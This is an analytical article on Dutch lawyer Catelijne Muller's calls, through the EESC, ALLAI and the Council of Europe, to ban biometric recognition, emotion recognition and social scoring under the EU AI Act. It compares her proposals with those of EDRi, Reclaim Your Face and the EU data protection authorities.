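# Catelijne Muller's calls to ban biometric recognition and other AI uses under the EU AI Act

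## Who Muller is, what biometric recognition covers, and her first call for a ban (2017–2020)

Catelijne Muller is a Dutch lawyer and policy adviser who has argued since 2020 that the European Union should ban most biometric recognition. This is AI that uses people's faces, voices, gait, heart rate or other bodily and behavioural signals to work out who they are or what they are like. She also wants to ban emotion recognition, which infers feelings or intentions from such signals, and social scoring, which rates people on their conduct or characteristics and leads to worse treatment for some of them. She would permit narrow exceptions. The EU was then preparing its first general law on AI, now known as the AI Act. Data protection law governs what organisations do with personal data, whereas an AI law could forbid a use of the technology outright, for both companies and public authorities,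 in every member state.

Muller practised law for more than 14 years before she turned to European policy, according to her OECD AI website profile, *Catelijne Muller*. She is president of ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI that she founded with Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe. All three were members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018 to advise it. ALLAI (2026) announced that the Commission had appointed her in June 2026 to the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives technical advice on putting the law into practice.

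Her most visible platform has been the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups. Muller, from its Workers' Group, has been its rapporteur on AI, drafting opinions for the other members to debate and vote on. The wording may be hers, but the adopted text is the Committee's collective position. It is not binding, so the Commission, Parliament and member states can ignore it, though they don't always. When the Commission announced the expert group, Muller said that it had fully taken up requests the Committee had made nine months earlier, EU Reporter wrote, though as rapporteur she was judging her own work. The expert group recommended a ban on mass-scale AI scoring of individuals and restraint in mass surveillance, and ALLAI highlighted both in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The demand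 about scoring is therefore older than the one about biometrics.

### Four uses of biometric data

People often say "facial recognition" when they mean several different things. The clearest map of Muller's own usage comes from a later ALLAI policy brief, where Muller (2023), in *Biometric Recognition*, sorts the field by purpose:

- Verification compares a person's biometric data with data stored earlier from that same person (one-to-one). A phone that unlocks for its owner's face does this, as does a biometric lock on a laboratory door.
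- Identification compares one person's data with many records in a database (one-to-many). A station camera that checks passing faces against a police watchlist would be an example.
- Categorisation assigns a person to a group. An advertising display might guess a viewer's age or gender and change the advert to suit.
- Assessment supposedly reads a person's traits, behaviour, emotions or intentions. Think of software that scores a job applicant on tone of voice.

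Categorisation and assessment do not require knowing who the person is. The advertising display, for example, works just as well on a stranger. This explains much of the legal argument below.

The list is organized by purpose rather than technique, which matters because a single camera or microphone can serve all four purposes. A ban on "facial recognition" would cover unlocking a phone with a face but not software that analyzes an applicant's voice. In the 2023 brief, Muller proposed allowing verification to continue, provided it did not become a loophole, and banning the other three uses, with carve-outs for exceptional cases.

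The Commission's White Paper of February 2020, a consultation document that sketched the future law, focused more narrowly on remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance in public places.

### Human-in-command

Muller's path to calling for a ban began with a general principle about human control of AI. In May 2017 the EESC adopted an opinion on AI and society, with Muller as rapporteur. The vote was 159 to 3 with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish text in the EU's Official Journal, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). The Committee asked for a "human-in-command" approach, under which machines remain machines and people keep control of them. In the press release, the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller said she meant more than technical control. People should also decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including whether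 to accept AI that might endanger their safety, privacy or autonomy.

The 2017 recommendations supported one outright ban, on autonomous weapons, and did not mention biometrics. The Committee also did not seem very worried about privacy law. The EESC's Dutch draft, *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), says the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, protects digitally supplied personal information to a considerable extent, and asks only for good monitoring.

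The slogan's meaning shifted slightly. In 2018, according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller used "in command" in a more modest sense: a human must be able to explain the reasons for a machine's decision. By 2020 it had become a principle for legislators. In the EESC's *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an opinion Muller drafted in reply to the Commission, the Committee found the Commission's White Paper slightly "fatalistic", as if AI "overcomes us" and leaves no choice but to regulate its use. ("Overcomes" looks like a literal translation of the Dutch *overkomt*, "happens to", which the 2017 draft had used for the same idea.) The Committee urged the Commission to always keep open the option of not accepting a given type or use of AI at all.

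This argument supports a ban more readily than a rule that manages risk. Under the regime the Commission had outlined for high-risk AI, the vendor of the voice-scoring software would document the training data, report the accuracy, arrange for human oversight and pass an assessment before selling the product. These steps make the system better or safer, but none requires anyone to decide whether employers should be judging applicants this way at all. Muller (2020) called that "question zero" in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights*, a June report for the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and is the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. The question is whether we want to allow a particular system or use, "and if so, under what conditions".

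Still, the principle only allows people to refuse a technology. People can be fully in command and decide that they want cameras everywhere. The Committee also welcomed risk-based regulation, and in her report Muller would keep it for many applications while reserving a stricter, precautionary approach for those that pose unacceptable risks. To argue that people should refuse biometric recognition, she needed reasons specific to that technology.

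### From a "smart strategy" to a prohibition

In February 2020, Muller was not yet asking for a ban. *AI outlook Europe initiates AI regulation introducing the principle of trustworthy AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2020) reported that an earlier, leaked draft of the White Paper had considered prohibiting facial recognition for three to five years. The published version dropped the idea and promised a broad European debate instead. In Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*, European Digital Rights warned about deploying mass surveillance before anyone understood its effects.

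Muller's first reaction was much warmer. Within days, Dignum, Muller and Theodorou called the Commission's approach "a smart strategy" in *First analysis of the EU Whitepaper on AI*. They argued that it bought time to think while stressing the limits that the GDPR already set. They quoted Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager's view that the GDPR as it stood meant "don't use it", since nobody could obtain valid consent. The article contains the complaint about fatalism and the option of refusing a type of AI altogether, but does not apply that option to biometrics.

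Four months later the position had hardened. Muller's Council of Europe report is dated 24 June 2020, and the responsible EESC section adopted the White Paper opinion the next day. The two texts share whole sentences on biometric recognition, so on this subject the Committee's words are close to her own. The pandemic may have contributed to the change, since the Committee discusses tracing apps in a long chapter of the opinion and warns there that emergency measures tend to stay.

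The full Committee adopted the opinion on 15 July by 207 votes to 0, with 6 abstentions. It recommended that the EU allow biometric recognition only with a scientifically proven effect, in a controlled environment and under strict conditions. It wanted to ban "widespread" use of biometric recognition for surveillance, or to track, assess or categorise people, their behaviour or their emotions. It also wanted emotion detection kept out of workplaces because, it said, the method has no scientific basis.

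The vote is weak evidence of how employers felt about this clause. No member voted against, even though the body includes employers, but the vote covered the whole opinion, much of it about research, skills, liability and the coronavirus.

The Committee also left "widespread", "controlled environments" and "strict conditions" undefined, and a legislator would have had to define them. Read literally, "any use" includes the phone lock, which Muller exempted three years later. The EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the opinion for the public, left out "widespread", which made the demand sound more absolute than the text members had voted for. The workplace clause has no qualifier like "widespread".

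The test of a proven effect is also a far stronger argument against emotion recognition than against identification. Emotion recognition fails the test if, as Muller maintained, no sound evidence shows that a face or voice reveals what someone feels. But a camera that reliably matches faces to a watchlist passes, and the better it works, the more thoroughly it can track people. She needed an argument based on rights to oppose that use.

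### The gap in the GDPR

Muller's first legal argument was that existing law might not cover some uses of biometric recognition. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data, produced by specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, "which allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Muller called the requirement of unique identification crucial. Software that watches pupils' behaviour in class doesn't need to identify anyone uniquely, and neither does an insurer's system that sorts people into groups by likely health problems. She wrote that such uses "might not fall under the definition". She supported this with recital 51 of the GDPR, an explanatory passage under which photographs count as biometric data only when a specific technical process allows unique identification or authentication.

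"Might" is the right word, because the definition depends on what the data allow, and a detailed face scan taken to read someone's mood could well allow identification even if the operator has no interest in it. Her point is stronger against the GDPR's separate ban on processing biometric data, which applies only where the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. People assessed by a system built purely for that purpose lose this extra protection, though the GDPR's ordinary rules, such as those on legal basis and transparency, still apply because footage of a recognisable person is personal data.

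This was a big change from February, when she and her co-authors had cited the GDPR's restrictions as one reason to be patient. It was also a reason to put the ban in an AI law, because a ban based on how a system is used would apply whether or not the system's data met a definition designed for identification.

### Being watched

Her other legal argument would apply even if data protection law had no gaps. Muller wrote that privacy debates about AI concentrate on data. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life, covers much more, and she grouped its content under three headings: general privacy; physical, psychological and moral integrity; and identity and autonomy. Facial recognition means that people are constantly watched, followed and identified. They may then adapt their behaviour to whatever they take the norm to be, which lawyers call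 a "chilling effect", and power shifts towards whoever runs the cameras. On this view, deleting the images at once does not help, because the watching itself is the intrusion.

She extended the argument to free expression and assembly. People in a crowd normally have what she called "group anonymity", which they lose if software can identify every face. Her example was Hong Kong, where protesters wore masks and pointed lasers at cameras to avoid recognition.

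The Committee stated that science had proven that people behave differently when they know that someone is following them. But the works Muller cited for this in her own report were legal and theoretical, among them a German monograph on the chilling effect as a constitutional argument. They show that the idea has standing in law but do not measure how many people stay at home because of a camera. Hong Kong is also an awkward example, because the protesters there changed their behaviour but still took part.

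It is also difficult to move from this argument to a ban because an interference with Article 8 can be lawful if it is proportionate. Muller noted a case in which the High Court in Cardiff accepted that facial recognition affects the right to private life but still found its use lawful. The Court of Appeal overturned that judgment in August 2020, after her report, mainly because the rules left the police too much discretion, but it left in place the finding that the use was proportionate. She also cited a French court that had ruled against facial recognition in schools. A ban would settle in advance a balance that courts weigh case by case, so the chilling effect must be general and serious enough to justify one. In 2020, Muller asserted this more than she demonstrated it.

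The two arguments apply to different parts of her taxonomy, and neither gives much reason to object to a biometric phone lock. The gap in the GDPR concerns categorisation and assessment, which can be done without knowing who someone is. The chilling effect is strongest for identification in public, though she thought that systems claiming to read emotions intruded even further on psychological integrity.

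### Red lines in the Council of Europe report

Muller wrote the June 2020 report in her own name for a committee that was considering whether the Council of Europe needed a legal framework for AI. The cover carries a disclaimer that her opinions do not necessarily reflect those of the committee or the Council. She listed uses of AI for which governments could draw "red lines". The first was indiscriminate facial recognition and other biometric recognition, by the state or by private actors. The others were AI-powered mass surveillance; tracking, assessing, profiling, scoring and nudging people through biometric and behaviour recognition; social scoring, which the EESC opinion did not propose to ban in general; and covert AI systems, deepfakes and human-AI interfaces.

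In June, Muller's red lines marked uses that could call for "a ban, moratorium and/or strong restrictions", which gave governments a range of options. Three weeks later, the EESC chose the strongest, a ban, for widespread biometric surveillance and assessment.

The report is more specific than the opinion about exceptions. Muller named national security and medical treatment or diagnosis as examples, and required that any exceptional use be evidence-based, necessary and proportionate, in a controlled environment and, where applicable, for a limited time. Whoever wants to use the system would have to show that it meets these conditions. National security is still a large exception in a proposal against mass surveillance, because states often invoke it to justify such surveillance. Her examples did not include ordinary policing, but she introduced them with "such as", which left room for it.

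## Her case against the Commission's proposal (2021–2023)

The exceptions Muller sketched in 2020 left room for police use. In its April 2021 proposal for an AI Act, the Commission wanted to ban biometric recognition only for police use, and only in part.

The proposal sorted AI by risk. The top tier consisted of four prohibited practices. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission slide deck for national officials, listed these as harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of specific groups, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement. The second tier covered high-risk systems, which suppliers could sell if they met set requirements. The third tier covered systems whose operators only had to tell people about them.

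### What the biometric ban left out

The ban applied only to identification that was real-time, remote, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. Muller based her criticism on what each of these four conditions excluded. The definitions, which the website AI-Regulation compiled in *Facial Recognition* (2021), support most of her points.

"Real-time" meant without significant delay. The police couldn't avoid the rule by waiting a few minutes, but they could run the same search on last week's recordings. "Remote" meant comparing people at a distance with a database, without knowing beforehand whether the person sought would be there, so it didn't cover an officer who stops someone and scans their face with a phone. Another set of European Commission slides, *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, put such identity checks outside the AI rules altogether, along with comparing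 faces with social media photos, for which it named the company Clearview. Data protection law for the police would govern both.

The term "publicly accessible" was fairly broad, covering privately owned places such as shops and cinemas, but not offices, factories or anything online. The "law enforcement" condition narrowed the ban most, because it meant the ban applied only to the police and other bodies with public powers, not to employers, shops or football clubs.

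Even where all four conditions held, the police could use live identification for three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
- to find suspects in 32 categories of crime, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

The 32 categories of crime range from murder and terrorism to fraud and product piracy. National law had to permit the use, so a member state could choose not to allow any. A judge or independent authority also had to approve each use, though in urgent cases approval could come afterwards.

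In her 2023 brief, Muller concluded, fairly, that the ban covered few kinds of biometric recognition and even fewer of the organisations that use it. Her list of what "remains allowed" is less exact, because a practice that the AI Act did not ban could still be illegal under other law. The European Commission pointed out that anyone other than the police had to comply with the GDPR, which prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, a paper on the prohibited practices, said more carefully that outside law enforcement, all biometric recognition "could in principle remain possible".

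The GDPR addresses identification well but categorisation and emotion recognition poorly, a gap Muller had already found in 2020. The Commission's proposal kept this gap. It copied the GDPR's definition of biometric data, which requires that the data allow unique identification, and used it to define emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. On a strict reading, software that guessed people's ages from data too coarse to identify anyone would have escaped even the duty to tell people it was being used on them.

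### A shopping centre under both sets of rules

Suppose a shopping centre uses four systems. Cameras compare every visitor's face with pictures of people the centre has banned. Advertising screens guess the viewer's age, other cameras read shoppers' moods, and a staff door opens when an employee's face matches their stored picture.

| Use | The 2021 proposal | Muller's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting banned visitors | Legal as high-risk AI, subject to the GDPR | Ban |
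| Guessing age for adverts | Legal if the centre tells people | Ban |
| Reading moods | Legal if the centre tells people | Ban |
| Opening the staff door | No specific rule | Legal, at least for sensitive rooms |

The proposal's oddest result, shown in the first row, is that it restricted police more than the centre's guards. If the centre could satisfy the GDPR, its guards could scan every face live, all day, without asking a judge. A police officer standing beside them would need a national law, one of the three purposes and an authorisation to do the same. The high-risk rules imposed some duties on the guards' system, such as logging its use and having two people confirm a match before anyone acted on it, but they did not require the centre to have a serious reason for the search.

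Muller would permit a staff door that compares a face with one employee's stored picture, which is verification, but would ban one that searches the pictures of all staff for a match, which is one-to-many identification. The employee at the door may notice no difference. She probably had this sort of loophole in mind when she warned against misuse of the exception for verification.

### What the Committee asked for

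The EESC adopted its opinion on the proposal, again with Muller as rapporteur, on 22 September 2021 by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The German text, the EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021), contains four demands on biometrics, which the Committee described as largely in line with a joint call by the EU's data protection authorities that June. It wanted to ban:

- automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other biometric features, in publicly and privately accessible spaces, except for authentication in certain cases such as access to security-sensitive rooms;
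- automated recognition of behavioural signals in the same spaces;
- sorting people from biometric data by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground on which Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination;
- inferring people's emotions, behaviour, intentions or traits, except in very specific cases such as some health uses where a patient's emotions matter.

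Some summaries made this sound much milder. *EESC approves Catelijne Muller’s Opinion on the EU AI Act*, a news item on AI-Regulation, reported a call for an absolute ban on real-time identification, which is only part of the first demand. The EESC's official English summary, *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, is closer. It gives the demand as a ban on automated biometric recognition in both kinds of space, "except for very specific cases".

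The ban proposed in 2021 dropped the 2020 qualifier "widespread" and also covered private spaces. Muller's Council of Europe report had named national security and medical treatment as possible exceptions, whereas the 2021 opinion mentioned authentication and health but no exception for the police, even to find a missing child. A year later, the German parliament's digital committee asked her whether the AI Act should leave security agencies to separate rules. *AIA* (Muller and Schöppl, 2022), her written answers with an ALLAI colleague, advised against this, partly because the EU has no agreed definition of national security. That does not rule out an exception inside the Act, but it is less accommodating than her 2020 position.

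In the opinion's summary, the health exception applies to behavioural signals, but in the detailed list it applies only to inferring emotions and traits. It is therefore unclear whether the exception would cover a care home that used cameras to notice an unsteady walk. The third demand would also stop a shop from using a face scan to estimate whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol, because Article 21 of the Charter includes age. The Committee may have wanted that, but it didn't discuss the case.

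Muller also wanted to widen the proposal's ban on manipulation, which applied only if the AI used a subliminal technique or exploited a vulnerability, and also required physical or psychological harm. The EESC proposed banning any AI meant to change someone's behaviour in a way that harms fundamental rights, health, safety, democracy or the rule of law, and gave changing how people vote as an example.

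### Where scoring becomes social scoring

The Commission's draft banned public authorities from scoring people's trustworthiness based on their behaviour or personality if this led to bad treatment in an unrelated context or treatment out of proportion to what they had done. Muller objected that the ban did not cover companies and did not clearly separate social scoring from the ordinary evaluations that banks, schools and employers make.

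Her solution was to judge the score by the information that goes into it. In *AI in Europe*, the EESC's press release on the opinion, she drew the line at information that is "not reasonably relevant or proportionate". *Draft AI Act*, ALLAI's own analysis by Muller and Dignum, proposed almost the same test. This test has a clear advantage over a ban limited to public authorities, because a person refused a flat because of irrelevant gossip is no better off if the landlord is a company.

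In a loan application, income, existing debts and missed payments are relevant on any reading, while the applicant's political opinions are not. It is harder to classify information that predicts repayment but has little to do with it, such as the applicant's postcode or whether their friends have defaulted. If "relevant" means "predictive", the test excludes very little, since a bank has no reason to pay for data that don't improve its predictions. If it means that the information must bear on this particular applicant's ability to repay, the test excludes much more, but someone has to decide which information qualifies.

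The EESC seems to have wanted the stricter meaning. In a passage on policing, it objected to software that treats people as suspects because they share an address, a nationality, debts or the behaviour of friends and relatives with a convicted offender. The same objection would apply to the postcode and the friends in the loan case. But the opinion doesn't extend it to lending, and a bank would reply that all statistical lending relies on comparing applicants with other people.

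"Proportionate" adds a requirement beyond relevance, since five years of bank transactions may all be relevant to a €500 loan and still be far more than the lender needs.

The press release made this less clear by giving eligibility for a loan or mortgage as an example of what a wider ban should rule out. Taken literally, that would end automated credit scoring. But the opinion itself left credit scoring on the high-risk list and asked the Commission to add systems that decide on access to other essential private services. The Committee would have had little reason to do this if it wanted to ban them all, so the target must have been loan decisions based on social behaviour.

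A clear speaking voice is relevant to a job in a call centre but hardly relevant to one in a warehouse. If software infers "leadership" from that voice, the inference is relevant only if it is true. For hiring, ALLAI went beyond the relevance test. In *AIA in-depth*, a series of papers on the proposal, it called for moving certain AI-driven decisions on hiring and dismissal to the list of prohibited practices. In the same series, it called for adding the prediction of benefit fraud to the high-risk list, but by September 2022 Muller and Schöppl wanted to ban that as well.

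### High-risk as a seal of approval

Muller's broadest objection was to the high-risk category itself. *EESC approves Catelijne Muller’s Opinion on the EU AI Act* quotes the Committee's warning that listing contested uses there could lead to the "normalisation and mainstreaming" of practices whose benefits to society are doubtful or absent. The EESC's *Protect workers, support small businesses and safeguard fundamental rights in AI legislation* reports that Muller extended this argument to the courts at a summit in November 2021. She said that AI "didn't go to law school" and that listing judicial uses risked normalising systems that nobody was ready for.

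Lie detection is one example of what worried her. The proposal classed police polygraphs and tools that detect a person's emotional state as high-risk (Ni Loideain, 2021). In principle, the accuracy requirement for high-risk systems should keep a useless lie detector off the market. But Muller and Schöppl pointed out that suppliers would assess most of these systems themselves, and that outside assessment would be largely limited to biometric identification. A police force that bought a lie detector assessed by its supplier could then tell a defendant that the product met European requirements.

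The Commission had anticipated some of this in Recital 41 of the proposal, which stated that a high-risk classification does not mean that using a system is lawful, and mentioned polygraphs and emotion detection in particular. The EESC thought the recital needed to be clearer about existing law. Muller's objection was also partly about how people would behave, and a recital is unlikely to change how a purchasing department interprets a conformity mark.

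Still, normalisation was a prediction, and neither the Committee nor ALLAI offered evidence that regulating a contested technology makes it more common. Regulation could also make it less common. Many of these systems were already on sale in 2021 with no AI-specific requirements, and new costs might have driven some off the market. The argument is strongest for uses with no demonstrated benefit, because the rules make those products respectable without making them useful, and weaker for identification, which the police want because it can work.

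The Committee also made a more modest request that does not depend on the prediction. It asked for a provision, missing from the draft, to cover systems when it is clear from the start, or becomes clear during the assessment, that meeting the requirements will not reduce the risk enough.

### Crowds, recordings and private cameras

The Commission had largely accepted Muller's argument about the chilling effect of live identification. In Recital 18 of its proposal, it acknowledged that such systems can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling. Muller and the Commission disagreed about whether this concern should apply only to live systems used by police.

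The Commission reasoned that live use leaves little time to check or correct a match. That is a good reason to worry more about errors in live use, since officers may stop the wrong person within seconds, but it doesn't address the loss of what Muller called group anonymity. Demonstrators who know that the police can identify everyone in the footage a week later lose the protection of the crowd almost as completely as those identified on the spot.

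In the 2023 brief Muller also argued that if the law restrained only public bodies, expertise and data would collect in private companies already dominant in democratic life. This is plausible in the shopping centre, where guards could build up a system that the local police would be barred from operating. However, the GDPR would limit the guards, and a ban on police use would remove an important customer for the technology. Muller didn't weigh either point. Her conclusion does follow if being watched is itself the harm, since who owns the camera then matters little.

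### Can software read emotions?

The Committee repeated in 2021 that emotion recognition has no sound scientific basis. In her 2023 brief, Muller applied this criticism to systems that use gait, heart rate and temperature as well as faces and voices. She said "a recent meta-study" had concluded that AI can at most recognise how one person interprets another's biometric features.

She most likely meant *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published in 2019. They reviewed more than 1,000 studies on whether facial movements reveal six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People scowl when angry more often than chance, but on average less than about 30% of the time, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Expressions also vary between cultures, between situations and between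 people in the same situation, so software may detect a scowl accurately without establishing what it means.

If this is her source, it supports her claims about faces well. It covers heart rate, gait and temperature in much less detail, and it doesn't examine whether software can predict job performance or criminality, which Muller discusses under the same heading. For those claims she relies on a lack of good evidence. That is a reasonable ground for barring employers from using the software, but it doesn't prove that every such signal is worthless.

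In 2025 Benjamin Nelson and colleagues published *Evaluating the performance of general purpose large language models in identifying human facial emotions*, which tested three AI models on a standard set of photographs of actors posing emotions. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Two of them matched or beat human raters, though the models often misread fear. The models had learned to give the label that people would give, which is roughly the ability Muller conceded. A test of her actual claim would need people who are really feeling something, and an independent way to know what it is.

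The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called most criticism of emotion recognition misguided and said it ignores potential benefits. Biometric Update's *Emotion recognition tech violates EU fundamental rights* reports that the American privacy organisation EPIC told the Dutch data protection authority in December 2024 that there was a "complete lack of scientific evidence that these systems work". That claim is much easier to defend for recognising feelings than for recognising expressions, which the software plainly can do.

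EPIC made a separate argument that the systems violate fundamental rights, and Muller's case has the same two parts. Better technology could invalidate the claim that emotion recognition doesn't work, as well as the objection to unfair decisions, to the extent that they result from misreadings. But it would strengthen her claim that emotion recognition intrudes on private life and mental integrity, since a job applicant has more to fear from software that can detect nervousness than from software that guesses.

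Her exceptions depend on accuracy too. The 2021 opinion says that emotion recognition has no sound scientific basis and then permits it for some patients, which makes little sense if the software cannot detect what they feel. The 2023 brief resolves this by limiting exceptions to circumstances where the technology could have a "scientifically sound benefit". But more uses would qualify as the evidence improved, and an employer with a validated stress monitor might ask for an exception. To oppose it, Muller would have to rely on the rights argument alone and explain why a benefit can justify reading a patient's emotions but not an employee's.

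## Her position beside Reclaim Your Face, the data protection authorities and the opponents of a ban (2020–2023)

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, called for a ban in its paper *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* in May 2020, a month before Muller's Council of Europe report. Statewatch's *EU: Ban biometric mass surveillance!* reprints some of it. EDRi wrote that at least 15 European countries had experimented with the technology by the end of 2019, many of them with secretive companies and without public debate. It argued that the EU would never let a medicine onto the market before someone had shown that it worked, but had no such test for biometric systems. Muller's own position hardened that June, so the paper may have influenced her, but the timing doesn't prove it.

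### Reclaim Your Face

The paper grew into a campaign, Reclaim Your Face, which twelve groups launched in November 2020, according to EPIC's *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020). Its main tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the European Commission has to answer if a million people sign it. Wahl's *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2021) explains that the organisers wanted EU law to prohibit public and private bodies from using biometrics in indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted ways that can lead to mass surveillance.

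Reclaim Your Face failed as a petition. It closed on 1 August 2022 with "almost 80 thousand" signatures, by the campaign's own count in *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). That was less than a tenth of its target of a million, and nearly 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany. The campaign pointed out that all six initiatives that had ever reached a million used targeted advertising on social media, which it refused to do on principle. It was more successful as a coalition, with 76 organisations from 20 member states, including hackers, football supporters and a trade union. It also claimed local victories, such as in Karlsruhe, which dropped a plan in May 2021 for cameras that would flag conspicuous behaviour in the city centre after the local branch of the Chaos Computer Club complained.

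The campaign used "biometric mass surveillance" mainly to mean remote identification in places open to the public. EDRi's guide for lawmakers, *Remote biometric identification* (2023), argued that such systems are really many-to-many, because they scan everyone in view even when the police want only one person. On this account, a system is "remote" less because of distance than because it can scan people who haven't presented themselves and may not know about it. Ceiling cameras that pick out travellers who haven't enrolled are remote because they scan the whole airport hall, while a kiosk that scans only the traveller standing at it isn't, even if it searches a database.

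Muller instead drew the line between one-to-one and one-to-many matching. She would therefore ban a staff door that searches the pictures of all employees, whereas EDRi would leave it to data protection law so long as it scans only the employee standing there. EDRi added that even one-to-one matching can be unacceptable at work, where people can't easily refuse. EDRi's test is closer to the harm both objected to, the loss of anonymity in a crowd, but Muller's is easier to check because an inspector only needs to know whether the system compares a person with one record or many.

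### The data protection authorities

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. On 18 June 2021 they responded to the Commission's proposal in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021*. They called for a general ban on the automated recognition of faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and other human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context". They also wanted to ban large-scale identification online.

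The data protection authorities mainly argued that biometric recognition was disproportionate, because a system has to process the faces of everyone in a railway station to find a few people. Like Muller, they objected to later identification and to private security cameras as well as to live police use. A system can identify thousands of people within hours, so they didn't see how a delay would help. They also doubted that the police exceptions would limit anything, since the number of suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify leaving the system on.

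That last point strengthens Muller's case because it explains why a list of serious purposes might permit constant surveillance. But neither she nor the authorities offered any measurement of how many people surveillance deters.

The EESC adopted Muller's opinion three months later, and parts of it follow the authorities closely. It would forbid categorisation on the same grounds, and it uses the same example of patients whose emotions matter.

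### Three versions of a ban

EDRi set out its own demands that August in its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) and refined them in the 2023 guide. EDRi's *Strictly regulate high risk uses of biometrics*, a set of civil society amendments, added one possible exception for emotion recognition that assists people.

| | Muller and the EESC | EDRi | EDPB and EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces | Publicly and privately accessible | Publicly accessible, and online by 2023 | Publicly accessible, and online if large-scale |
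| Who may not use it | Public and private bodies | Public and private bodies | Public and private bodies |
| Live or later identification | Both | Both | Both |
| Emotion recognition | Ban, except some health uses | Ban, perhaps with an assistive exception | Ban, except some health and research uses |
| Categorisation | EESC: ban on discriminatory grounds. Muller: general ban | Ban in public spaces, and anywhere by traits such as gender or ethnicity | Ban on discriminatory grounds |
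| Social scoring | Ban for companies too, with a relevance test | Wider ban that also covers companies | Ban on every type |
| Exceptions for identification | No police exception in 2021, unspecified "exceptional uses" in 2023 | None | None in public spaces |

Muller and the EESC went further than the others on private spaces, as their ban would cover offices and factories. EDRi's separate call to prohibit AI that subjects workers and pupils to invasive surveillance narrows this difference.

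Muller was more accommodating on exceptions than EDRi, which said in January 2023 that any exception to a ban on remote identification, however small, would be like drilling a hole in a bucket. Ten weeks later, she presented her ban with carve-outs as a compromise, but she didn't specify which uses of identification would be exceptions, the question that most divided governments from campaigners. She and Schöppl had given healthcare as an example in their evidence to the German parliament, whereas a justice minister would probably have suggested the search for a missing child.

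### Drafting and campaigning

Muller mostly worked by proposing wording to policymakers. She and Dignum offered "actual textual proposals" in their analysis of the draft instead of general principles. She also had an institutional route through the EESC that no campaign group had. Parliament and the Council, where national ministers negotiate EU laws, both formally asked the EESC for its 2021 opinion.

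Reclaim Your Face trained more than 80 volunteers to collect signatures in streets and parks. Its members also complained to regulators about Clearview, which had built a face-search database, and the Italian and Greek authorities each fined the company €20 million. The campaign's methods partly overlapped with Muller's legal work, as EDRi also drafted amendments and campaigners met the members of Parliament working on the law.

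Muller's and EDRi's papers show no formal cooperation. In its 2021 submission, EDRi thanked 13 organisations and many individual experts, but not Muller or ALLAI. In the 2023 brief, Muller named the EDPS, the EESC, IBM and a majority of members of Parliament as sharing her view, but not EDRi. The campaign did quote an unnamed "insider" at the EESC who called its petition the "most politically powerful" ever.

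At a hearing in September 2022, the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, heard Catelijne Muller straight after Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a member of the Reclaim Your Face coalition. The official record, *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022), shows that they agreed on one contested point, that the AI Act should not exempt national security. Angela Müller spent her opening statement on transparency, the duties of organisations that use AI and the rights of people affected by it, and Catelijne Muller was the one who raised biometrics.

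### The missing child and the smart speaker

In June 2023 AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation unconnected with the Dutch police alert of the same name, warned that Parliament's version of the law would hamper searches for missing children. A Dutch member of parliament asked the government to stop the law from passing. The justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, replied that a total ban was undesirable (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van Haga*, 2023). She argued that in exceptional cases the police should be able to use live recognition to search urgently for a missing child or to prevent an imminent killing or terrorist attack. She did not promise to block the law, and she wanted the exceptions to stay narrow because of the intrusion on everyone else.

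This is a good argument for live identification in particular, because the police have a photograph and searching the recordings a day later may be too late. But the minister did not cite any child found through live recognition, so her answer does not show how large the benefit would be.

The campaigners replied that such an exception would grow. EDRi objected that the Commission's wording covered "potential victims of crime", which could justify searching at almost any time, and that its list of crimes included forging documents and trafficking in endangered plants. Lareo, an EDPS official, similarly said in Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* that once the infrastructure exists, even for missing children or imminent attacks, its uses may spread.

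That argument is persuasive against a permanent network, which a city would have to install before any child went missing, but less so against cameras that the police set up for one search, with a judge's permission, and then remove. EDRi would still object, because the cameras would scan every passer-by. The disagreement then shifts from how police powers grow to whether finding one child can ever justify scanning thousands of innocent people for a few hours, which neither side's evidence can settle.

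EDRi also argued that a facial match is only a probability, and mentioned a Dutch defendant whom a court acquitted in 2019 because a match fell short of proof. This uncertainty matters for a prosecution, but officers looking for a child need only a lead.

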